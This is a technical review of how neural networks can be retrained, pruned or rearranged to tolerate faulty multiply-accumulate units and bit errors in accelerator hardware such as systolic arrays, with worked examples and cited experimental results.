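# Retraining and changing neural networks to tolerate faults in accelerator hardware: methods, evidence and costs

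## How a neural network accelerator computes and how it fails

A neural network accelerator is a chip specialised for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind image recognition, speech recognition and language models. It contains thousands of small circuits, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. Some of these circuits compute wrongly because of manufacturing flaws, ageing, radiation or a supply voltage that is too low. Engineers usually handle such faults by adding hardware, but some researchers leave the hardware faulty and change the network instead. They retrain it around the known faults of one chip, train it under random errors so that it tolerates many different faults, or alter its structure so that errors do less harm. A network that tolerates errors also lets designers run a chip at a lower voltage or a faster clock than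 would otherwise be safe. How well these methods work depends on where in the calculation a fault occurs.

### The arithmetic of a layer

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *a*, the activations of the layer before it, and computes

y = Wa + b

where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants called biases. A simple non-linear activation function then turns each element of y into an input for the next layer. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Written out for a single output, the formula is yᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + … + bᵢ, a long sum of products, and nearly all of the computing effort goes into such sums. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, reduce to the same matrix products after some rearranging.

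Training sets the weights. A program runs examples through the network and uses a loss function to measure how far the outputs are from the right answers. For each weight, it then computes a gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this process many thousands of times. Running the trained network on new data is called inference. Training can also start from a finished network, hold some weights at zero and adjust the rest, which makes it possible to retrain around a fault.

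### One product through a systolic array

A multiply-accumulate (MAC) unit, which many papers call a processing element, is a circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. A systolic array is a grid of MAC units that pass data to their neighbours in step with the clock. The best-known examples are in Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the array grew from 128 × 128 units in 2017 to 256 × 256 in the Ironwood chip of 2025, and that most rival accelerators either started with systolic arrays or adopted them later. Systolic arrays are attractive because data inside the grid travel over short wires. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, the chip needs no memory access during a matrix multiplication.

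In a weight-stationary array, the weights stay in place while activations and partial sums move through the array. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure for a TPU-like chip. In a 2 × 2 example, a layer has weights w₁₁ = 2, w₁₂ = 1, w₂₁ = −1 and w₂₂ = 3, and activations a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 5. The chip first loads the weights for output y₁ into column 1 and those for y₂ into column 2. Activation a₁ then enters row 1 from the left, and a₂ enters row 2 one clock cycle later. Each unit multiplies the activation by its weight, adds the product to the partial sum from above, and passes the new sum down and the activation to the right.

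| Clock cycle | Column 1, row 1 (weight 2) | Column 1, row 2 (weight 1) | Column 2, row 1 (weight −1) | Column 2, row 2 (weight 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 4 = 8 | | | |
| 2 | | 8 + 1 × 5 = 13 | −1 × 4 = −4 | |
| 3 | | | | −4 + 3 × 5 = 11 |

Column 1 outputs y₁ = 13 after two cycles, and column 2 outputs y₂ = 11 after three. The empty cells waste little time in practice because the next input follows immediately, so an N × N array processes a batch of B inputs in about 2N + B cycles. Accumulators below the columns add the bias.

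The weight w₁₂ met its activation in one particular unit, column 1, row 2, and will do so for every input. Suppose that the adder in this unit has a defect that adds 64 to its result. Then y₁ comes out as 77 instead of 13, and it will be 64 too high for every later input as well, while y₂ stays correct. (A defect in the wire that passes activations to the right would spoil the other columns instead.)

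Real layers are much larger than the array, so the chip divides the weight matrix into N × N blocks, processes them one after another on the same units and adds up the partial results. With indices starting at zero, weight wᵢⱼ is assigned to the unit in row j mod N and column i mod N, where "mod" gives the remainder after division. The speech-recognition network that Zhang and colleagues tested has two layers of 2,000 by 2,000 weights. On a 256 × 256 array, each unit handles between 49 and 64 weights from each of these layers, and one broken unit affects all of them. In a convolutional layer, the weights that connect one input channel to one output channel all use the same unit, whatever their position in the filter.

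This fixed assignment of weights to units is a feature of the weight-stationary design. *DiP* (2024), a proposal for a more efficient array, lists common alternatives, including the output-stationary array, in which weights and activations both move and each unit accumulates one output. A broken unit there ruins whole outputs rather than particular weights. *SPMW* (2026), a programming model for designing accelerators, converts an output-stationary array into a weight-stationary one just by changing what each unit computes and passes to its neighbours. But a defence that removes the weights of a faulty unit requires knowing which weights those are, and most research on such defences assumes weight-stationary hardware.

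### Permanent faults, soft errors and timing errors

A permanent fault is a flaw that stays in the circuit. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford and Google study of defective servers, includes manufacturing defects, wear and design bugs in this category. It cites reports from large data-centre operators that roughly one chip in a thousand silently produces wrong results because of a defect. The usual simplified model is the stuck-at fault, in which a wire or memory cell always reads 0 or always reads 1. A permanent fault may cause errors only some of the time. A wire stuck at 1 does no harm when the correct value is 1, and some real defects cause errors only after a particular sequence of operations or at a particular temperature.

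Soft errors do not damage the hardware. A neutron from cosmic rays, or an alpha particle from the chip's packaging, deposits charge in the silicon and flips a stored bit. The error lasts until the chip overwrites that bit, so its duration depends on what the particle hit. A flipped activation is gone within a few cycles, whereas a flipped weight in a weight-stationary array affects the computation for every input until the chip loads the next block of weights.

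A timing error occurs when a sound circuit is too slow to finish its calculation before the clock ticks, so the next circuit reads an incomplete result. Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, state that a transistor's delay is roughly proportional to 1/(V − Vₜ), where V is the supply voltage and Vₜ is the threshold voltage at which the transistor switches on. Lowering V therefore slows the circuit, and so does ageing, which raises Vₜ by about 50 millivolts over ten years. Ageing slows the circuit more when the supply voltage is low. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, a round figure for illustration, those 50 millivolts lengthen the delay by 11% at a supply of 0.8 volts and by 20% at 0.6 volts. Timing errors occur only with inputs that use the circuit's slowest paths, and they disappear when the operator raises the voltage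 or slows the clock.

When these faults corrupt arithmetic, they change the result without causing a crash or a warning. If a fault turns 13 into 77, the accelerator passes on 77 just as it would have passed on 13. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty graphics processors in language-model training, uses the standard term for such errors, silent data corruption.

### Arithmetic, memory and control

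The same cause has different effects in different parts of the chip. Faults in memory can corrupt stored weights, inputs or intermediate results. Engineers can protect memory with error-correcting codes, a mature, low-overhead method that stores a few extra bits with each word so that a circuit can locate and repair a flipped bit. Arithmetic is harder to protect because a multiplier produces a new number instead of returning the one it received, as a memory should, and the simplest way to check that number is to compute it again. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study of low-voltage chips for robots, therefore leaves memory to error-correcting codes and concentrates on the computing circuits, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2018.

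Control logic determines when the units act, and its faults have different effects from those described above. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) simulates an output-stationary array in which each unit receives a "valid" bit and a "propagate" bit. A wrong valid bit makes a unit skip one multiplication, while a wrong propagate bit overwrites the unit's running sum with the one from the unit above. The propagate bit also travels downwards, so the corruption spreads to every unit below.

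Zhang and colleagues left out control logic because it occupies an insignificant part of a large array. That is reasonable for an array of 65,000 units but not for every chip. In *RedMulE-FT* (2025), a small fault-tolerant matrix engine, protecting the data added 2.3% to the area, and extending the protection to control signals added another 22.9%. Its designers expect the second figure to fall considerably in larger versions. Results on retraining mostly concern faults in the MAC units, so they apply poorly to a chip where control logic makes up much of the area that faults can hit.

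### Why the position of a wrong bit matters

The sum y₁ = 13 is 00001101 as an 8-bit number. Each bit is worth twice as much as the one to its right, from 1 at the right to 128 at the left. Flipping the lowest bit changes 13 to 12. Flipping the highest changes it to 141 if the chip reads the byte as an unsigned number, or to −115 in the usual signed format, where the top bit counts as −128. Suppose the two outputs are scores for two possible labels and the network picks the label with the larger score. The second output is 11, so the network still picks the first label if y₁ becomes 12, but picks the second if y₁ becomes −115.

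Partial sums need more bits than weights. A typical 8-bit accelerator stores them in 32 bits, so flipping the top bit changes the sum by about two billion. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults*, flipped single bits throughout a simulated accelerator and found the 32-bit registers far more sensitive than the 8-bit ones. The next stage of the chip reduces some of these errors when it converts the sum back to 8 bits. It drops the lowest bits, which removes many small errors, and clips anything too large to the limit of the 8-bit range. An error of two billion is therefore reduced to the largest value the format allows, which is still a serious error.

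The effect of a wrong bit depends even more on its position in floating-point numbers than in integers. Floating-point numbers store a fraction and an exponent, and a wrong exponent bit multiplies the value instead of adding to it. In the 16-bit format that Google's TPUs use, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 changes the value to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Hardware faults often affect the high-order bits, where errors do more harm. These bits depend on carries from all the bits below them, so they are computed last and are the first to fail when the voltage drops, as Xie and colleagues confirmed in circuit simulations. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, stuck-at faults also often reached the high-order bits of a MAC unit's output. Treating a fault as a single flipped bit is also a simplification. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used over three million simulator hours to study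 faults in a graphics processor and found that single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip corruptions.

### What conventional protection costs

The classic remedy for faulty logic is triple modular redundancy (TMR), in which three copies of a circuit do the same work and a voter passes on the majority result. Flad, Leyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems*, describe it as the most widely used form of redundancy, especially where radiation is strong, as in space. Two copies would reveal a disagreement but not which copy is right. TMR corrects the error immediately, provided that only one copy fails and the voter works. It does not require knowing where the fault is or how long it will last.

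Triple modular redundancy requires 200% extra computation. A 256 × 256 array would need 196,608 MAC units instead of 65,536, plus voters, and roughly three times the energy for its arithmetic. Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, call this impractical for power-hungry accelerators and triple only the most important 1% of a network's weights. Other conventional methods also have drawbacks. Discarding every chip with a defect wastes silicon. Adding a safety margin to the clock prevents timing errors from ageing, but as Sarmadi and colleagues point out, it makes the chip slower from the first day, years before the transistors have slowed.

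All of these methods aim to produce the exact sum, which a network seldom needs. In the example above, 12 served as well as 13. Networks also contain far more weights than their tasks require. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Special Session*, a survey of fault-tolerant deep learning, observe that in most networks only a fraction of the neurons cause severe errors when they fail. This redundancy requires no extra silicon, but it is not enough by itself, since a handful of faulty units out of 65,000 can ruin a network that has not been adapted to them. Unlike most programs, however, a network can be retrained so that its remaining weights compensate for much of what the disabled ones did.

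Liu and colleagues object that retraining takes a long time and needs training data, which the owner of a deployed chip may not have. Xie and colleagues reject it outright as too expensive for robots steered by large language models. That objection is much weaker for a small image classifier, so any assessment of retraining depends partly on the size of the network.

### The costs to watch

Training time counts once if every chip uses the same network, and once per chip if each needs its own version. Added circuits take up chip area, and added steps increase running time. In RedMulE-FT, for example, switching the redundancy off doubles the speed. Energy use overlaps with chip area and running time, but is worth listing separately because designers often accept errors to save energy.

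Clean accuracy is a network's accuracy on fault-free hardware, and it needs to be distinguished from accuracy under faults. Training for fault tolerance can lower clean accuracy, which also affects users whose chips have no faults. In *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies*, Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) ask whether a classifier that falls from 90% to 88% because of a fault is still acceptable. The answer depends on the application, since a drop of two percentage points may not matter in a photo album but may be too much in a car.

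Retraining around known faults requires testing each chip to produce a fault map, a list of its faulty units. This expense is easy to overlook. Manufacturers keep their tests short because test time is expensive, and some defects are hard to trigger. Of the 100 defective servers that Vavelidou and colleagues analysed in detail, only one reproduced its errors in tests of a single instruction; the others needed longer sequences, in some cases whole programs. Those servers used general-purpose processors. A MAC unit is a much simpler circuit with fewer ways to behave inconsistently, but a map made at the factory can still miss faults, and it cannot include those that develop as the chip ages. Jouppi and colleagues report that the matrix unit of Google's Ironwood has a built-in self-test engine that looks for defects before a chip enters service and again during operation.

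## Models of faults in the computing array

Researchers seldom have chips with known defects, so most test their defences on simulated faults. A fault model specifies which values go wrong, how often and by how much. The most detailed models simulate a defect's effects through individual logic gates, which makes them too slow for large networks. The coarsest change numbers at random inside an ordinary machine-learning program, which is fast enough to use during training but leaves out most of the chip. Ruospo and colleagues rate neutron-beam experiments on real hardware as the closest to reality, but beam time is expensive, experimenters cannot choose where the particles strike, and the chip is often unusable afterwards.

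### Stuck-at faults in a netlist

A netlist is a list of every logic gate in a circuit and the wires between them. To simulate a permanent fault at this level, researchers hold one wire at 0 or 1 while the circuit runs. Zhang and colleagues did this for a 256 × 256 weight-stationary array. They put faults only into the arithmetic circuits, at places chosen uniformly at random, and repeated each experiment ten times. One of their test networks recognised speech from TIMIT, a standard set of recorded sentences. Its accuracy on the test data fell from 74.13% on a fault-free array to 39.69% with four faulty MAC units.

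Four broken units out of 65,536, a fault rate of 0.006%, can cause a drop this large partly because the array reuses its units. Each hidden layer of this network has 2,000 outputs, and each column of the array computes seven or eight of them, so four broken units in four different columns corrupt about 31 outputs per layer. The next layer uses each of those 31 wrong activations in all 2,000 of its sums, so hardly any of its outputs are exactly right.

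These errors are harmful because many of them are in the high-order bits. With 8-bit weights and activations, no single product is larger than 16,384, and a full column of 256 products adds up to at most 4.2 million. If bit 24 of the 32-bit running sum (counting from 0) is stuck at 1, every positive sum is 16.8 million too high, four times the largest correct total. Of the 32 bit positions, 17 are worth more than the largest possible product, so a stuck bit in a random position is more likely than not to cause a serious error, though near the top it affects only sums of one sign. Zhang and colleagues found that with eight faulty units, the activations of the network's final layer were far larger than the correct ones.

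That pattern may not hold for other chips. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* examined a graphics processor in which flips became rarer towards the high-order bits, and the exponent bits of floating-point numbers were affected least. About half of all corrupted values were zero. The results are compatible because a rare flip in a high bit can still do more damage than many flips in low bits, but the share of severe faults measured on one design is a poor predictor of the share on another.

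Gate-level simulation is extremely slow. The graphics-processor study used its three million simulator hours on 63 small test programs instead of whole networks, and modeled only two of the processor's many cores. The researchers also had to discard fault sites that their test inputs would never exercise, which removed 78% of the candidate sites for one typical program.

Ruospo and colleagues point out that stuck-at faults and bit flips do not cover slow gates, broken wires or shorts between neighbouring wires, which matter more as transistors shrink. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* argues that the simplification is acceptable because the effects of most local defects spread along the same logic paths as those of a stuck-at fault, producing similar errors at the output. This argument is reasonable for the form of the errors but not for their timing, since some defects act only intermittently.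 To model timing, *LLM-PRISM* gives each simulated defect a fixed probability of acting at each training step, set to 1 for a defect that always acts.

### Bit flips in registers

A register-transfer description specifies what every register in a chip holds in each clock cycle, but not the gates between them. Faults at this level are usually flipped register bits, so the description is well suited to studying soft errors. It can include control signals, but it cannot show how a defect inside a multiplier would distort a product.

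Jonckers and colleagues used such a description of an 8-bit weight-stationary accelerator to find which registers matter. For each test image, they ran the network once without faults and then many times with one random bit flipped at a random clock cycle. They called a flip critical if it changed the predicted label. They tested a plain three-layer network and LeNet, a small convolutional network, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

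| Network and images | Clean accuracy | Critical flips, most vulnerable register |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, digits | 96.9% | about 25% |
| LeNet, digits | 98.6% | about 2.5% |
| LeNet, photographs | 70.8% | up to 30% |

The last column gives the chance of a wrong label once a flip has already happened in that register, not the loss of accuracy a user would see. The most vulnerable registers were the 32-bit accumulators below the columns. Errors in them can be very large, and they hold a growing sum for a long time while partial results arrive, which gives a particle more time to strike. The 32-bit registers inside the array came next, and they became less sensitive as the array grew. Flips in the 8-bit registers hardly ever changed a label. This was true even in the pooling registers, which pick the largest of several neighbouring values, although almost 18% of flips there in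 the smallest array altered LeNet's output numbers on the digits.

The choice of network and images mattered about as much as the choice of register. On the same digits, LeNet was ten times less vulnerable than the three-layer network, which Jonckers and colleagues attribute to LeNet's greater redundancy. It lost this advantage entirely on photographs. The researchers argue that a less accurate network gives less confident answers, so a smaller numerical error can make them wrong. This is plausible, but the images and the accuracy changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Fault-tolerance figures from digit recognition, a common test in this field, do not transfer to harder tasks.

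Register-level simulation is faster than gate-level simulation but still slow. Tonetto and colleagues found that simulating the first layer of ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, took between 29 minutes and more than six hours with the whole chip included, depending on the size of the array. Simulating only the array took between 4 and 20 seconds. Their tool simulates only the block of the matrix product that contains the fault and computes everything else in ordinary software, which makes it only 6% slower than software alone. This works well for a soft error, which corrupts one block, but a permanent fault corrupts every block that passes through the broken unit, so most of the saving would disappear.

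Testing every possible fault is rarely feasible. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026), a study of a circuit for a particle-physics experiment, estimates that covering all 211,245 signals with one fault per run would have taken about 488 days. The study instead injected several faults per run, at a rate several orders of magnitude higher than real radiation would cause, which made the simulation less faithful.

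### Maps of faulty units

A fault map records which MAC units are faulty but not how large their errors are. Simulating these faults takes almost no extra computation, because a program can change the weights assigned to faulty units and then run the network normally. The size of the errors does not matter if the chip bypasses its faulty units, since a bypassed unit always contributes zero. If the chip keeps using the faulty units, researchers must also assume what wrong values those units produce.

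*HyCA* (Liu, Chu and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for spare computing units, placed stuck bits in the registers of a 32 × 32 output-stationary array. It tested ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on the large photograph collection ImageNet, with 50 random fault patterns at each fault rate. Accuracy varied widely between patterns at the same rate. It mostly fell to zero once more than 1% of the units (about ten) were faulty, and some patterns did considerable damage at much lower rates. Average accuracy over many patterns can therefore look acceptable even when some individual chips are useless.

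The same study shows why a fault rate and a bit error rate are not comparable. Each of its MAC units has 64 register bits: 8 for the input, 8 for the weight, 16 for the product and 32 for the sum. A unit counts as faulty if any of these bits is wrong, so

fault rate = 1 − (1 − bit error rate)⁶⁴

A bit error rate of 0.01% makes 0.64% of the units faulty, and a rate of 0.1% makes 6.2% faulty. A network reported to tolerate 0.1% wrong bits has therefore tolerated about 62 times as many faulty units as one reported to tolerate 0.1% faulty units. The exponent depends on the design, and the formula covers only lasting errors in the array's registers. It does not apply to wrong bits in a weight memory, which can occur even when every MAC unit works, or to the gate-level faults of Zhang and colleagues, which lie between registers.

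### Random errors in the network's numbers

The most abstract fault models leave out the array and change the network's weights or activations directly. Ning, Ge and colleagues (2020) set out three such models in *FTT-NAS*, their paper on a method that searches for fault-tolerant network structures.

Their model of soft errors in memory flips bits at random. For a correct value x₀ with Q bits, of which l come after the binary point, the faulty value is

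x′ = 2⁻ˡ (2ˡx₀ ⊕ e), where e = e₁ + 2e₂ + 4e₃ + … + 2^(Q−1) e_Q

Multiplying by 2ˡ turns the value into a whole number, and ⊕ flips each bit of this number where e has a 1. Each of e₁ to e_Q is 1 with probability p, independently of the others. If x₀ is 13 (00001101 in binary) and only e₃ is 1, the result is 9 (00001001). For small p, the chance that a number contains at least one wrong bit is about Q × p.

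Faulty arithmetic needs a different formula. Ning and colleagues derived theirs from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic consists of small tables in memory that engineers can rewrite. When radiation flips an entry in a table that forms part of an adder, the adder's result is too high or too low by a power of two whenever the inputs select that entry. The error remains until the chip reloads its tables. This gives the bit-bias model:

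x′ = x₀ + 2⁻ˡ (±e₁ ± 2e₂ ± 4e₃ ± … ± 2^(Q−1) e_Q)

Each sign is plus or minus with equal probability. With e₃ alone equal to 1, 13 becomes either 9 or 17, whereas a bit flip in that position can only produce 9. To speed up the simulation, Ning and colleagues allow at most one such error per output of a convolutional layer:

y = g(W ⊛ x + b + θ · 2^(α−l) · (−1)^β)

Here g is the activation function and ⊛ is convolution. The switch θ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, α selects one of the Q bit positions with equal probability, and β selects the sign. With 8-bit outputs, a quarter of the errors are at least a quarter of the full range.

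The probability p is much larger than the error rate of a single operation, because each output is a sum of many products. If the layer has c input channels and k × k filters, and p_m is the error rate per multiply-accumulate operation, then

p = p_m × c × k²

With 64 input channels, 3 × 3 filters and a p_m of 10⁻⁵, each output depends on 576 operations, so p is 0.00576 and about 0.58% of the outputs are wrong. In a layer that produces 64 channels of 32 × 32 values, roughly 377 values are wrong per image. With 512 input channels, the share rises to 4.6%. The formula is an approximation that overestimates the error rate when errors are common. At a p_m of 10⁻⁴ and 512 channels, it gives 46%, while the exact probability of at least one error is 37%.

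The third model describes stuck weights in resistive memory, an experimental technology that stores each weight as the electrical resistance of a cell and multiplies inside the memory itself. A cell stuck at high resistance turns its weight into 0. A cell stuck at low resistance pushes the weight to the largest magnitude the format allows, R, and keeps its sign. In formulas:

W′ = (1 − θ) · W + θ · e, where e = R · sgn(W) · m

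The switch θ is 1 with probability p₀ + p₁, the combined rate of both faults. The second switch, m, is 1 with probability p₁/(p₀ + p₁) and selects the large value instead of zero.

Ning and colleagues applied the arithmetic and stuck-weight models to three common image classifiers, which they had trained on CIFAR-10 without protection. The table gives accuracy in per cent. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would give about 10%.

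| Network | No errors | Arithmetic errors, p_m = 10⁻⁵ | Arithmetic errors, p_m = 10⁻⁴ | 4% of weights stuck | 8% of weights stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7 | 63.4 | 10.0 | 64.8 | 17.8 |
| VGG-16 | 93.1 | 21.4 | 10.0 | 45.7 | 14.3 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 92.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 26.2 | 11.7 |

ResNet-18's accuracy drops abruptly, from 89.1% at a p_m of 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 11.5% at 3 × 10⁻⁵. The number of wrong values does not fully explain the loss of accuracy. MobileNet-V2 needs about a sixth as many operations as ResNet-18, so it should suffer fewer errors, yet its accuracy is already at chance level at 3 × 10⁻⁶.

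The stuck-weight experiments assume about five weights stuck at zero for every one stuck at the maximum. Ning and colleagues took this ratio from measurements of a real device, but elsewhere in the paper they quote the same measurements the other way round, with 1.75% of cells stuck at zero and 9.04% at the maximum. A weight forced to its maximum generally does more harm than one forced to zero, so if the second version is correct, the table understates the damage.

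Models like these add only a few operations per layer, so they can run inside the training loop. They are also easy to adapt to other hardware. For example, *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) zeroes random blocks of four products in language models.

### Testing the assumptions

Random-error models usually treat every error as independent. The formula for p assumes that each addition has its own adder, and Ning and colleagues acknowledge that errors would accumulate differently on an accelerator that reuses its units, as systolic arrays do. In a weight-stationary array with at least 64 columns, one broken unit can corrupt an entire output channel of a 64-channel layer. The errors then affect 1.6% of the outputs, in the same channel for every image, whereas the random model would scatter them over all the channels. Errors also followed regular patterns in simulations of graphics processors.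 In *LLM-PRISM*, a fault in a matrix unit damaged 3 × 3 patches of the result, always in the same bit, and a fault in a cache line damaged a whole row. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, errors recurred at fixed intervals in memory, such as every 8 or 16 values.

Fault models that leave out the hardware can also overestimate how often faults change a network's output. Tonetto and colleagues compared software-only injection with register-level injection on ten image classifiers. On average, 2.98% of the faults injected in software changed the predicted label, compared with 0.55% of those injected at register level. The hardware masks many faults, for instance when a corrupted weight is multiplied by an activation of zero. But a single corrupted register can spoil several outputs, and a software model with one wrong value per fault does not reproduce this. It is therefore hard to predict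 whether a random-error test is too harsh or too lenient for a given chip.

Assuming that faults are spread uniformly is another simplification, because manufacturing defects tend to cluster. Liu, Chu and colleagues simulated both clustered and random patterns when they compared designs with spare units. Clustering could either help or harm an unprotected network. If the four faulty units in the speech experiment shared a column, they would corrupt seven or eight outputs per layer instead of about 31, but the combined errors would be larger. There is also no agreed fault rate to test. Liu, Chu and colleagues found little published evidence on realistic rates and widely differing choices in earlier work, so they tested rates from 0% to 6% of units. Zhang and colleagues tested rates up to 50%.

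Most array models also assume that the control logic works. In the graphics-processor study, a single fault in the control logic often corrupted between 20% and 75% of a core's output. Individual faults in the arithmetic units usually did less damage, but those units take up most of the area and so contain most of the faults. Control faults can also halt the machine, which retraining cannot fix. Sraw and Deepak (2021), in *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for fault analysis and alleviation in accelerator systems*, injected errors into an accelerator running on an FPGA. More than 90% of single-bit errors had no effect, but with 16 errors per run, the system halted in more than 1% of runs. Some halts came from corrupted instructions, more than half of which were for moving data. The paper is carelessly edited, with placeholder text left in one section, so the exact figures deserve caution,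 but this kind of failure is credible.

Studies of known faults generally assume a complete and correct fault map. The faulty column is easy to find because its output differs from the expected value, but the row is harder to find. If a stuck bit changes a weight by e, the column's output changes by e times the activation in that row. A test that feeds the same activation into every row therefore produces the same deviation whichever row contains the fault. *FLARE* (Venkatasubramanian, Wan and Cadambe, 2026) gives each row a different test input, chosen so that no two inputs share a common factor. With inputs of 3, 5, 7 and 11, a deviation of 20 is divisible only by 5, so the fault is in the second row and e is 4. A deviation of 30 is divisible by both 3 and 5, so a second test is needed. For 16-bit numbers and a 256 × 256 array, one test finds the row with a probability above 98%.

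The method covers only faults in the weight registers and assumes at most one per column. But at a fault rate of 1%, a column of 256 units contains 2.6 faulty ones on average. The test must also trigger the fault, so engineers load weights of all zeros and then all ones to expose bits stuck at either value, though this can still miss intermittent defects.

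## Pruning and retraining a network around one chip's known faults

Engineers who have a fault map can stop using the faulty units. The network loses the weights that those units would have processed, but no longer receives wrong numbers from them. Zhang and colleagues proposed this method in 2018 and called it fault-aware pruning. Engineers normally prune networks to make them smaller or faster, and earlier research had shown that many networks can lose a large share of their weights with little effect on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used that tolerance to keep defective chips usable. Where pruning alone reduced accuracy too much, they retrained the remaining weights.

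### Bypassing a faulty unit

A faulty unit can still corrupt the output when its weight is set to zero. In the earlier 2 × 2 example, a defective adder in column 1, row 2 made the output 64 too high. With a weight of zero, the product 1 × 5 disappears but the adder still adds the extra 64, so the partial sum of 8 from the unit above becomes 72. A defect in the weight register can also prevent it from storing a zero. If the bit worth 64 is stuck at 1, a weight of zero becomes 64, and the unit adds 64 × 5 = 320.

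Zhang and colleagues therefore gave every MAC unit a bypass path that carries the partial sum from the unit above straight to the unit below. The chip turns on this path wherever the fault map lists a faulty unit. In the example, column 1 then outputs 8, which is still wrong, but only by the missing product of 5. The bypass circuitry adds about 9% to the area, compared with 200% for triple modular redundancy, and does not slow the array down.

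A bypass works for defects in the multiplier, the adder or the weight register. It does not help if the bypass itself is defective, or if the defect is in the wire that passes activations to the right, because the rest of the row would still receive wrong values. The bypass and the wire are small compared with a multiplier, so a randomly placed defect is less likely to hit them.

Older fault-tolerant arrays disable the entire row or column that contains a faulty unit and treat what remains as a smaller array. The results are exact and the network needs no changes, but computation is much slower. If 1% of the units in a 256 × 256 array are faulty, the chance that a column has no faulty units is 0.99²⁵⁶, or 7.6%, which leaves about 20 usable columns. Pruning keeps the other 99% of the units in use.

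### Which weights disappear

The fixed assignment of weights to units determines which weights the network loses. Suppose a layer has an 8 × 8 weight matrix, the array is 4 × 4, and the unit in row 1, column 2 (counting from zero) is faulty. This unit processes every weight wᵢⱼ for which j mod 4 is 1 and i mod 4 is 2, so the network loses w₂₁, w₂₅, w₆₁ and w₆₅. Outputs y₂ and y₆ no longer depend on activations a₁ and a₅, while the other six outputs stay exact.

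Four weights out of 64 is one sixteenth, the same share as one unit out of 16. A layer that uses the whole array evenly loses about the same share of its weights as the share of the chip's units that are bypassed. For the speech network on a 256 × 256 array, bypassing four faulty units removes at most 256 of the 4 million weights in each of the two sets of connections between its hidden layers. Leaving the same four units active nearly halved the network's accuracy.

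Convolutional layers lose the same share of weights but in larger pieces. All the weights in a kernel, the set linking one input channel to one output channel, use the same unit, so a fault in that unit removes the whole kernel.

The first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 96 filters, each made of three 11 × 11 kernels, one for each colour of the input image. On a 256 × 256 array, this layer uses only 288 units, in 3 rows (one per colour) and 96 columns (one per filter). Most faults on the chip fall outside these units, but each fault within them removes 121 weights. If half of all units are faulty, a filter has a one-in-eight chance of losing all three of its kernels, so about 12 of the 96 filters would stop responding to the image. A fully connected layer with 2,000 inputs fares much better at the same fault rate, because each of its outputs still receives roughly 1,000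 inputs.

The results of pruning without retraining fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues' digit and speech networks, which have only fully connected layers, lost almost no accuracy with up to 25% of units faulty, while AlexNet's accuracy fell markedly as the fault rate rose. The researchers attribute this partly to the mapping and suggest that a better one might help, but they did not test one. AlexNet also had a harder task, recognising objects in photographs, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from its convolutional layers. NYU's *Efficient Hardware for Deep Learning*, a summary by the same group, mentions that later work extended the method to other mappings.

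### Choosing which weights to lose

The chip determines how many weights are pruned, but a program can influence which ones. The order of the outputs in a layer is arbitrary, so the program can rearrange the columns of the array until the faulty units coincide with weights that matter little. The best-known method of this kind is SalvageDNN, which Muhammad Abdullah Hanif and Muhammad Shafique published in 2020. It estimates each weight's saliency, meaning its importance to the network's accuracy, and then looks for the arrangement of each layer that minimises the total saliency of the weights on faulty units.

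Hanif illustrates the method in *Robust and Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Systems* with four small filters on a 4 × 4 array. Each filter occupies one column, and each of its positions has its own row, so a single fault removes one weight instead of a whole kernel.

| Array row | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.63 | 0.25 | 0.59 | −0.71 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.41 | −0.39 | 0.55 |
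| 3 | −0.22 | −0.43 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.67 | −0.66 |

Suppose two units are faulty, one in row 1 of column 1 and one in row 2 of column 4, and take a weight's magnitude as a rough measure of its saliency. With the filters in their original order, the network loses a weight of −0.63 from filter 1 and one of 0.55 from filter 4, a total magnitude of 1.18. If filter 2 moves to column 1 and filter 1 to column 4, the network loses 0.25 from each, a total of 0.50, and none of the 24 possible orders gives a lower total.

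Rearranging the filters also rearranges the layer's outputs, so the next layer has to expect them in the new order. If P is the matrix that reorders the outputs y, and W₂ holds the weights of the next layer, then

W₂y = (W₂Pᵀ)(Py)

A program can therefore reorder the columns of W₂ once, before loading the network, so the chip does no extra work. The rearranged network would give the same answers as the original on a fault-free chip.

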